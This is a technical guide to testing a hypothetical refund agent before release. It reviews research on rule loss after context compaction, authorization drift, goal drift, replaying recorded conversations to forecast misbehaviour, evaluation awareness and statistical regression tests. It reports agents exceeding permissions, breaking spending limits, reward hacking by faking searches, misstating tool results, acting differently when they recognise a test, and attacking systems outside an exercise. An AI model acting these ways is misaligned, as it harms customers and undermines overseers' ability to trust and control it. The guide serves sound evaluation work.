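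Neither defence in the study fully worked. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered r from 0.50 to 0.33, compared with 0.07 for neutral memories. A filter removed every biased memory from the benchmark, but in 50 harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. Switching memory off can also hurt performance. In a test cited by Du, agents completed over 80% of linked tasks across several sessions with active memory, and about 45% with only a long context. The shop can have the harness ignore the notes and ask the customer for the few arguments that decide where money goes.

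### Rules lost when the harness shortens the context

When a conversation grows too long, many harnesses compact it by replacing older messages with a short summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow rules after compaction. In each of nine tasks, an agent receives a rule, such as a $100 limit on purchases, does routine work for a while, and then gets a request that would break the rule. Code checks the resulting tool call. The main experiment had 1,323 runs with seven models, including runs with attacks and defences.

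With the full history, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, models broke rules in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For the purchase limit, the violation rate rose by 43 percentage points. The rate rose by 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a social security number, and by 50 points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a refund limit.

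Chen then looked for the cause. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in a long, uncompacted conversation. It broke the rule 60% of the time when working from a summary that left the rule out, and 0% of the time when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Its good result in the main experiment came from the summaries it wrote. It broke the rules in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, compared with 7% when it worked from its own. If the shop uses a cheaper model to write summaries, a change in that model can change who gets a refund, so the baseline has to record which model writes them.

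Where the rule appears also matters. Compaction had no effect when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but violations rose by 50 points when it was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in memory and 33 when it came from a tool. The refund agent gets its $100 limit from a tool, `fetch_policy`, so compaction could make it more likely to break that limit. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) similarly found that, over successive turns, coding agents followed rules in a project's policy files better than rules in users' messages.

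Chen deliberately made the summaries short. The rule survived in 88% of summaries with a 300-word budget and in 23% with a 15-word budget. Repeated compaction raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds. Other compaction methods may lose such instructions even more often, since *Lost in Compaction* reports that an average of 17% survive.

*Governance Decay* proposes pinning the rules, so that the harness adds them back word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and prevented every violation in the main experiment. Agents with pinned rules also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% for agents with the rule in the full history. Pinning failed in 17% of runs when a later message, falsely labelled as coming from the operator, cancelled the rule. For refunds, the payment service should also reject any amount over $100 without a recorded approval,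 since that check works even if the rule is no longer in the model's context.

A model can stop following a rule that is still in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models three things to do in every reply and five to avoid. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of replies at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. These were formatting rules, and Gamage did not test whether models stop following security rules at the same rate. Models can also stop following numerical limits. In an example from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), GPT-5.4 recommended $349 headphones eight turns after the user had ruled out anything above $50. A shop that checks only whether each reply includes the order number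 could miss that its agent has started promising refunds despite a ban.

### Agents that exceed their authority

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that exceed their permissions without being attacked. It counts a single unauthorised call as drift, so no baseline is needed. Its "data drift" is also unrelated to a change in inputs, so the table calls it data access.

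| Kind | Example on the refund agent | Where in a task it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Reads the customer's unrelated orders | 20% to 50% of the way through |
| Scope | Cancels the customer's next delivery as well | 60% to 80% |
| Time | Keeps checking the account after the refund is complete | 60% to 80% |
| Tool | Uses `adjust_order_balance` when only `process_refund` is allowed | After 70% |

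Each of the 648 tasks has a permitted route and a tempting shortcut, and code compares the agent's calls with a list of violations. The study covers 13 models and 25,207 runs. With ordinary tool calling, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models completed at least 90% of the tasks and overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. The overstepping was usually avoidable, because 86% of the tasks analysed had at least one run that succeeded without it. But when people checked 20 tasks, they found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them, so agents may have had no acceptable way to finish some tasks. Since every task contains a temptation, the rates are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

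Cao and colleagues suggest that agents overstep because they are eager to help, but acknowledge that their comparison cannot identify the cause. The models differ in training and architecture as well as in ability, and a weak model may overstep less only because it does less. The timing of violations is also ambiguous, because agents tend to gather information before acting on it, so excessive reading would peak early even if their caution never changed. The curves give each position as a fraction of the run, so they can't show whether longer sessions lead to more violations.

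Finding a cause requires changing one condition and keeping the rest fixed. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) did this with tasks that agents could not complete within the rules. Adding a harness that pushed agents to keep working raised the violation rate from 38.9% to 68.8% across three open models, and from zero to 27.1% in a commercial one. The rate fell again when a simulated user asked questions, but not when the user stayed quiet. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compares pairs of runs with and without such pressure. In half of the 439 pairs where only the pressured agent broke a rule, it did so before receiving any reminder beyond the initial instruction to finish. An instruction such as "stay with the customer until the problem is solved" therefore deserves its own test, with a customer whose problem the agent isn't allowed to solve.

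### Whether agents keep their goal

An agent can break a rule while still pursuing the right goal, or it can lose the goal itself. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran one of the strongest recent experiments on the second problem. Agents managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged them to favour companies with low emissions. At each step, the researchers calculated

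GD = 0.5 − 0.5 · (S − M) / T

where S is the money invested in line with the goal, M the money invested against it, and T the total budget. A score of 0 means that the agent follows its goal completely, and 1 means that it pursues the opposite. If it invests $75 of $100 in line with the goal and $25 against it, GD is 0.25.

Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while all the newer models showed zero or near-zero drift. When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly moved further from the goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it. In a harder version, where the goal changed partway through, most models recognised the new goal but did not sell the investments that GPT-4o-mini had left them. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests. The takeovers in the first test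 all started from one drifted run, and results from a second environment, a hospital emergency room, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Still, a shop that lets a cheap model open conversations and passes hard ones to a better model should test the handover with a history that already contains a mistake.

Pressure can also build within one model's session. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 requests in random order, so later requests were no harder on average than earlier ones. GPT-5 mini had an instruction to favour speed over an extra security check, but the code contained comments in favour of security. The model broke the instruction in all ten runs by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely did so in this test but broke its instructions in others.

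The newest agents appear to stay on task much more reliably when nobody is pressuring them to deviate. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built computer games over roughly a thousand model calls and several compactions. A judge found that 100% of the sampled steps by GPT-6 Astra and 99.7% of those by GPT-6.1 Sol still served the task. Kimi K3 scored 96.1%, and most of its lapses broke a rule about how to work, such as starting to code when asked only to plan. Chen and Gamage also saw agents continue the task after losing a restriction. The refund agent's long scenarios should therefore focus on whether it still observes its limits, because it is unlikely to forget that it is handling a refund.

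### Varying length, memory and compaction separately

In real use, long sessions also tend to accumulate notes and trigger compaction, so recorded sessions cannot show whether length, notes or compaction caused a change in behavior. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports that 82% of a deployed agent's replies respected a length limit early in a session and 62% did after the fifteenth turn, but users who stay that long may differ from those who leave earlier. Errors can also make sessions longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one.

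The shop can instead assign the conditions itself. Every run below ends with the same request, a refund for a $140 kettle without a recorded approval. The agent reads the policy near the start of each run and should escalate the request.

| Run | Earlier messages | Memory | History | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Empty | Complete | | |
| B | 42 | Empty | Complete | A | A longer session |
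| C | 2, padded to the length of B | Empty | Complete | A | More text without more turns |
| D | 2 | Neutral notes | Complete | A | Having any memory |
| E | 2 | Notes that the customer hates waiting | Complete | D | The content of the notes |
| F | 42 | Empty | Summary | B | Compaction |
| G | 42 | Empty | Same summary with the $100 rule added | F | Losing the rule |

Run C is needed because the evidence on long sessions conflicts. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave older models the same operations one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history, and all at once. Mittal concluded that the number of steps causes the decline and that shortening the history makes it worse. In Gamage's experiment, failures rose with the amount of text, not the number of turns. Both may be right, because Mittal's tasks required tracking values such as account balances,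 while Gamage's tested obedience to rules.

1. Write the 42 messages once, about routine matters such as delivery times, and reuse them in every long run. Take the agent's side from a session in which it followed the policy, because Menon and colleagues showed that models can copy an earlier agent's mistakes.
2. Match the notes in D and E in number and length.
3. Have the harness write several summaries for F, since they will vary, and record which ones keep the $100 rule. Use the ones that lost it for G.
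4. Run every condition several times, and repeat the whole set with a twin request that has an approval on record.
5. Grade the path as well as the final state. In an airline test from *Concordat* (2026), an agent changed bookings without the customer's confirmation in 13 tasks, and 8 of them still received full marks because the database ended up as expected.
6. Repeat B with 10, 20 and 30 messages. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, drift was most frequent in the later middle of most types of session, so a test of only the shortest and longest could miss it.

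If failures rise in F and disappear in G, the shop should pin the rule. If they already rise in B and C, the harness can repeat the rule shortly before each payment or remove tool results that the agent no longer needs. A rise in B alone suggests that the number of turns is the cause, and staff could take over conversations beyond a certain length. The agent may also fetch the policy again before it decides, and the shop can require this for every refund. A final set of runs should combine the long history, the biased notes and the summary, because conditions that are harmless separately may cause failures together.

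## Replaying recorded use before a release

A shop that has run its refund agent for a few months has thousands of recorded conversations with customers. It can test a new version of the agent by running it on those records. Nobody has to invent the requests. Because they come in the same proportions as in real use, the shop can also estimate how often the new version will misbehave with ordinary customers, which it can't do with a set of deliberately hard scenarios.

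OpenAI replays past conversations before it releases a model, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with what those models did after release.

### From recorded conversations to predicted rates

On the refund agent, the method would work like this:

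1. The shop picks customer messages at random from recent conversations and removes personal details. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message, a part called the prefix, and discards the rest.
2. The candidate version writes the next response to each prefix. For an agent, this includes every tool call it makes before its next message to the customer.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
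4. The shop adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the judge's instructions for each one, and counts. The share of responses with a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judge scores real conversations with the same instructions, and the shop compares the two rates.

Write X for the candidate, Y for the version now in use, and X → Y for the responses that X gives to prefixes recorded with Y. For a misbehaviour c, the forecast is

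r_c(X) ≈ r_c(X → Y)

Williams and colleagues measure the error as a factor, max(forecast/actual, actual/forecast). If the actual rate is 20 in 100,000, forecasts of 10 and 40 are both wrong by a factor of 2.

### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned forbidden content, and the rest mostly covered dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before its release, then improved the method and registered new ones on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but not entirely in advance. The forecasts for the two earlier models were retrospective.

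These five categories show the range of results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
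| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5× across all the models. Where the rate of forbidden content changed by at least 1.5×, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts. That test also uses real prompts, but they were chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, so the comparison suggests that a random sample predicts everyday behaviour better than a collection of hard cases. With smaller changes included, the scores were closer, at 20 of 27 for replay and 16 of 27 for Challenging Prompts.

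Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 predicted its behavior about as well as replay did. The data did not support the researchers' main hypothesis that replay would do better (p = 0.66). Replay came closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A team doesn't know beforehand which categories will change, so it can't pick the better method for each. It can still treat a large predicted change as a reason to read the replayed conversations.

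To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This splits the ratio of forecast to actual rate into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor reflects the difference between old and new conversations, and the second reflects how far the replay setup departs from real operation. The largest errors came mostly from the setup. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5× instead of 21×. The researchers suspect their software for generating responses differed from the production software, and they have since fixed this. The shop can run the same check before it has a candidate by replaying its current agent on that agent's own records.

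The browser trick in the last row of the table is called calculator hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers intended. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They later found it when they ran the audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 release, so replay would have revealed it before the actual release. However, this is only one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and the GPT-5.4 forecast shows that replay can badly underestimate a known behaviour.

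### When the agent takes a different action

Most of that evidence comes from chat, where a response is mainly text. Replay is harder for agents. Suppose the recorded agent looked up an order and escalated the case, but the candidate calls `process_refund`. The payment service never received that call, so the recording holds no result for it. Sending the call to the real service could cause the very harm the test is meant to predict. The result has to come from somewhere else:

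| Source of the result | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stored result | The candidate makes the same call as the recorded agent | The candidate makes any other call |
| Rebuilt environment | The shop can restore its orders, policies and payments as they were at that moment | The data belonged to another company, or nobody saved it |
| A model that imitates the tool | The candidate makes a call that nobody expected | The model invents an order or contradicts an earlier result |

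Williams and colleagues combined all three for OpenAI's Codex agent. They used about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees for which they had the complete code, and had a language model supply the tool results. The model had access to the original run, a database of past calls and read-only versions of network services, and could run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time. The original run helped it reproduce temporary faults, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

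The researchers measured realism by showing another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task, in random order, and asking it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the instructions of both models over eight rounds, and a more capable judge might still see a difference.

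A forecast depends more on the agent misbehaving as often in replay as in real use. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex tasks, most misbehavior rates were close to the real ones, roughly within the error bars.

OpenAI has since used the method to compare a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 replayed Codex tasks (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it flagged GPT-6 Astra more often for searching for credentials. Part of the apparent improvement may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed, because it relied on the models' written reasoning, and in other tests GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour. In the realism test, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time.

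The refund shop has an easier job, because most of its tools read its own databases. It can restore those from backups and direct payments to a copy of the payment records. It may need a model to imitate only outside services, such as the courier's tracking page. The log should record where each tool result came from, because if the candidate fails mainly after imitated results, the imitation may be at fault.

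### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It can distort results in either direction. A model may behave better because it expects to be graded, or take more risks because it believes nothing around it is real. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

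Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave a complete conversation to a separate instance of the model and asked whether the conversation came from real use or a test. Second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. Third, another monitor looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

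| | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking | SWE-bench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

So replay was close to real use on all three measures. The separate instance mostly recognised the other tests by obvious cues in their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Writing the tests more carefully can probably remove some of these cues. Igor Ivanov reports in a forum comment that he made tests for scheming indistinguishable from production data.

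Agents are harder to convince that replayed tasks are real. On the replayed Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original runs came from a mix of models, so the gap does not measure the realism of the replay alone. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, but the check covers only awareness that the models put into words.

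Unexpected events can also make an agent suspect that it is being tested. A reply under the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives tool errors and files that have changed since the model last read them as examples, and adds that this seems to happen in real use too. A stress test with failing tools may therefore make the agent suspicious even if the simulated customers are realistic. The shop should check the agent's reasoning for signs of suspicion, if the supplier makes it available, and report the runs where they appear separately.

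Newer models show more signs of awareness that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 50.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at the highest reasoning effort. It concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more such signs than GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage from OpenAI that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

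A model that suspects it is being tested may still act carelessly. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises without telling it whether the internet was off limits, and the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation, but the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced the attacks. If the model attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. However, other models have attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

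### What past conversations leave out

Rare failures may not appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and few companies have as many records as OpenAI. If the shop replays 2,000 conversations, a failure that affects one in 10,000 has an 18% chance of appearing. The shop can replay more of the risky conversations, such as claims that staff have approved a large refund, and then weight the results to reflect how common those conversations are in real use. OpenAI's LASER tool has a similar purpose, and combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating. Neither approach can find a failure that no recorded conversation would trigger.

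Customers also adapt to a new agent. If the candidate pays out more readily, they may start to ask for more, but the recorded messages are replies to the old agent. OpenAI's method regenerates only one response, so it doesn't include customers' reactions to that response. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Differences between old and new conversations caused only modest errors from one GPT-5 model to the next, but Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold after a large change in what a model can do.

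The prefix also contains the old agent's mistakes. If that agent promised a refund against policy, the candidate has to deal with a promise it might never have made. The shop should score such conversations separately, since they test how the candidate repairs a mistake rather than whether it would have made one.

The researchers now think that sampling the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts, although a longer period covers seasonal changes. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next. OpenAI had edited its system prompts during those weeks, so customers did not cause all of this variation. Before Christmas, the refund shop could replay conversations from the last month and from the previous January.

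Recorded conversations from any period leave out tools and policies introduced later. They can't show whether customers' requests for the new `adjust_order_balance` will confuse the agent, or what the agent will do in the first outage of a new payment service. Testing those conditions still requires invented scenarios.

Privacy rules narrow the sample further. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically, and published only aggregate results. It also excluded business accounts, temporary chats and, for technical reasons, conversations with attachments. The forecasts therefore best describe the users who remain in the sample.

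Removing personal details is also harder for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent's tools need them. If the shop deletes the order number from a message, `get_order` has nothing to look up. The shop should instead replace each name and number with an invented one, and make the same replacement in the copy of the database. If another company supplies the candidate model, the shop also needs to check that it is allowed to send customers' messages to that company.

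### Replay with public conversations

Auditors and researchers outside a company normally can't see its conversations. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. They had three GPT-5 models write new final responses to 100,000 of these conversations. The rates they predicted from WildChat were off by an average of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for predictions from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time.

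Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Old prompts can reveal a new fault: GPT-5.1 used the browser as a calculator about as often in the public conversations as in real use, although those conversations predate the model by more than a year. Outsiders also lack access to a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the judge made the predictions only somewhat worse on average, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

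Public chats are a poor substitute for records of agent use. In the six categories most connected with agent work, such as inventing tool results, Sheahan and Carroll report prediction errors about 37 times larger than in the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× across all misalignment categories, so the two figures were probably calculated differently. A separate measure also showed worse predictions for the agent-related categories. The chats are too different from agent work, since about two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages. A shop with no agent records would learn more from replaying emails that customers had sent to its support staff, because those contain real refund requests.

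### Shadow runs and limited releases

In a shadow run, the candidate receives live requests alongside the current agent, but only the current agent answers the customer. In a limited release, the candidate serves a small group of customers.

| | Replay | Shadow run | Limited release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Past | Live | Live |
| Lookups | Stored, rebuilt or imitated | Real | Real |
| Refunds by the candidate | Go to a copy of the payment records | Go to a copy of the payment records | Move real money |
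| Customers can react to the candidate | No | No | Yes |
| Speed | A month of requests in hours | As fast as customers write | As fast as customers write |

A shadow run uses today's requests and documents, so it can catch a problem that began this week. But the two agents can interfere with each other. Suppose the current agent refunds the $64 kettle, and the candidate looks up the order a minute later. The candidate sees that the shop has already refunded the order and correctly refuses to do it again. Anyone comparing the two outcomes would mistakenly count the refusal as an error. To avoid this, the candidate should read a copy of the customer's records taken at the start of the conversation.

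The conversations also diverge once the two agents respond differently. If the candidate asks for a photo of the leak and the current agent doesn't, the customer never sends one. From then on, the shadow run has the same problem as replay, so the shop can safely compare the agents only at the first point where they differ.

Only a limited release shows how customers respond to the new agent, and it puts those customers at risk. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of customers on September 3 and planned a wider release over the following days, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. OpenAI had also restricted the model's use inside the company at first. The refund shop could replay last month's conversations, run the new agent in shadow for a week, and then let it handle refunds of up to $20 to limit the loss from each wrong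 payment.

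## Deciding whether a new version is worse

Suppose the refund agent's current version handles 164 of 200 replayed requests correctly and a new version handles 154. The new version may be worse, or the gap may be due to chance. To tell which, the shop has to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed and the smallest drop its test can detect.

### What one run shows

An agent chooses its words partly at random, and a small early difference can change everything it does afterwards. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs of one coding agent on the same task that were identical for the first 93 tokens. In one run, the model then decided to search for a piece of code, looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the other, it decided to check the source code, searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.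 The temperature was 0, which should remove chance, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still make runs differ.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 agent setups ten times each on 500 programming tasks. For each setup, the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

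Three runs of each version are not enough to tell whether the new one is worse. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing ranked the weaker one higher 28% to 44% of the time, because results varied more between runs of the same pairing than between pairings.

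To compare two versions of the refund agent, the shop can follow these steps:

1. Run a null test to measure the noise.
2. Decide the smallest fall that matters.
3. Work out how many requests and repeats it takes to detect that fall.
4. Run both versions on the same requests during the same hours, so that any change in the supplier's service affects both.
5. Report the difference, its margin of error and the falls that the test could have missed.

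### The null test

A null test compares the current version with itself, so any difference it finds is noise. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, gave a small model the same 150 maths problems ten times, and its score ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. The scores differed by at least 3 points in 10 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, so treating a gap of that size as a real change would have raised 10 false alarms. A paired test, which compares the results problem by problem, raised none.

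The null test also shows how often two identical runs disagree on the same request, which affects how many requests the shop needs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran a language model on 25,282 test questions, and 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Agents probably vary more, since the median in Liu and Han's reruns was 13% on the hardest tasks.

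### How many requests a comparison needs

The smallest fall that matters depends on how much harm the extra failures do. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a month, a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% means 300 more failures a month. The shop also chooses the test's significance level and power. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a fall of the chosen size.

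If each version gets its own random sample, the number of requests per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a two-sided 5% level and 80% power. So n is about 7.85 times the combined variance of the two versions' results, divided by the square of the fall in success rate. For success rates of 80% and 77%, n is 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,900 requests per version.

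If both versions get the same requests, what matters is d, the share of requests on which exactly one version succeeds:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · d / (p₁ − p₂)²

With d = 10%, the shop needs 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.0009, or about 870 shared requests. Sharing requests helps because a hard request lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a slightly more exact version of this formula. In 40 comparisons of real models, the formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula. Kotawala also warns that three of five common formulas and calculators give half the correct number if the user multiplies their result by the usual correction for pairing.

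Because the formula squares the fall, detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many requests. With d = 10%:

| Shared requests | Smallest fall detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 points |
| 200 | 6.3 points |
| 870 | 3.0 points |
| 7,850 | 1.0 point |

If d is 13%, detecting a 3-point fall takes about 1,130 requests. The shop should report which falls its test was likely to miss. With 870 requests and d = 10%, the test would detect a 1-point fall only about 15% of the time. For a type of request that makes up 5% of the sample, it could reliably detect only falls of 13 points or more.

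### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the requests on which the two versions disagree. The results of the 200 replayed requests might look like this:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 150 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 32 |

The versions' results differ on 18 requests. The new version failed 14 of these and the old version failed the other 4. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to fail any of the 18, and the chance of the new version failing at least 14 would be only 1.5%, so it is probably worse. If the shop treated the same results as two separate samples, it would calculate a chance of 11% and might dismiss the fall as noise. The fall could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points.

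Kübler and colleagues use this one-sided form of the test. With about 20,000 questions, the test detected a 0.3-point drop in a model that stored part of its working memory at lower precision. *NeutronGym* (2026) reports the number of disagreements beside each p-value (the 1.5% in the example), so readers can see how few cases a result depends on.

Equal scores can also hide many changes. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. Typically, the share of questions whose result changed was about five times the change in the score. In 145 comparisons the scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models still got different questions right. If the new refund agent had failed 14 requests that the old one got right, and got right 14 that the old one failed, its score would not have changed. Somebody should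 still read the 14 new failures, because they might all be complaints about burns.

Questions whose results never change lengthen the test without making it more useful. Kübler and colleagues removed almost half of one benchmark and kept more than 85% of the changed results. The shop could trim its everyday requests in the same way. But it should keep severe scenarios that the agent always passes, because it needs to know when the agent first fails one.

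### More requests or more repeats

A team with few recorded requests can run each one several times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the noise in a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model answering differently each time. For two versions on n shared requests with m runs each, the variance of the measured difference is

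(T + R/m) / n

T measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from request to request, and R is the noise between runs. Repeating each request reduces only R. Suppose T is 0.02 and R is 0.08, which add up to the 0.10 used above. Five runs per request reduce the total to 0.036, so the shop needs about 310 requests instead of 870. But it has to run each version about 1,570 times instead of 870, and it would need at least about 170 requests however many times it repeated each one.

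Wang found that R is usually larger than T when both models answer the same questions, so repeats often help. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, combining pairing with averaging lowered the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Repeated runs cost money, though estimates vary widely. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that a complex agent run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each. In those experiments, a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, needed 78% fewer runs. An ordinary test does not allow early stopping. Zhou and colleagues point out that a team that keeps checking its p-value will eventually find a "significant" difference between identical systems, a problem that also affects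 alarms on live data.

### Average success and consistency

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may still be unreliable. Sierra introduced pass^k with τ-bench to measure consistency. It is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row, averaged over tasks. If every run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ

and 90% success gives 0.9⁸, or 43%, for eight successes in a row. To estimate pass^k for a task with c successes in n runs, testers calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

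C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If four of five runs succeed, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 40%.

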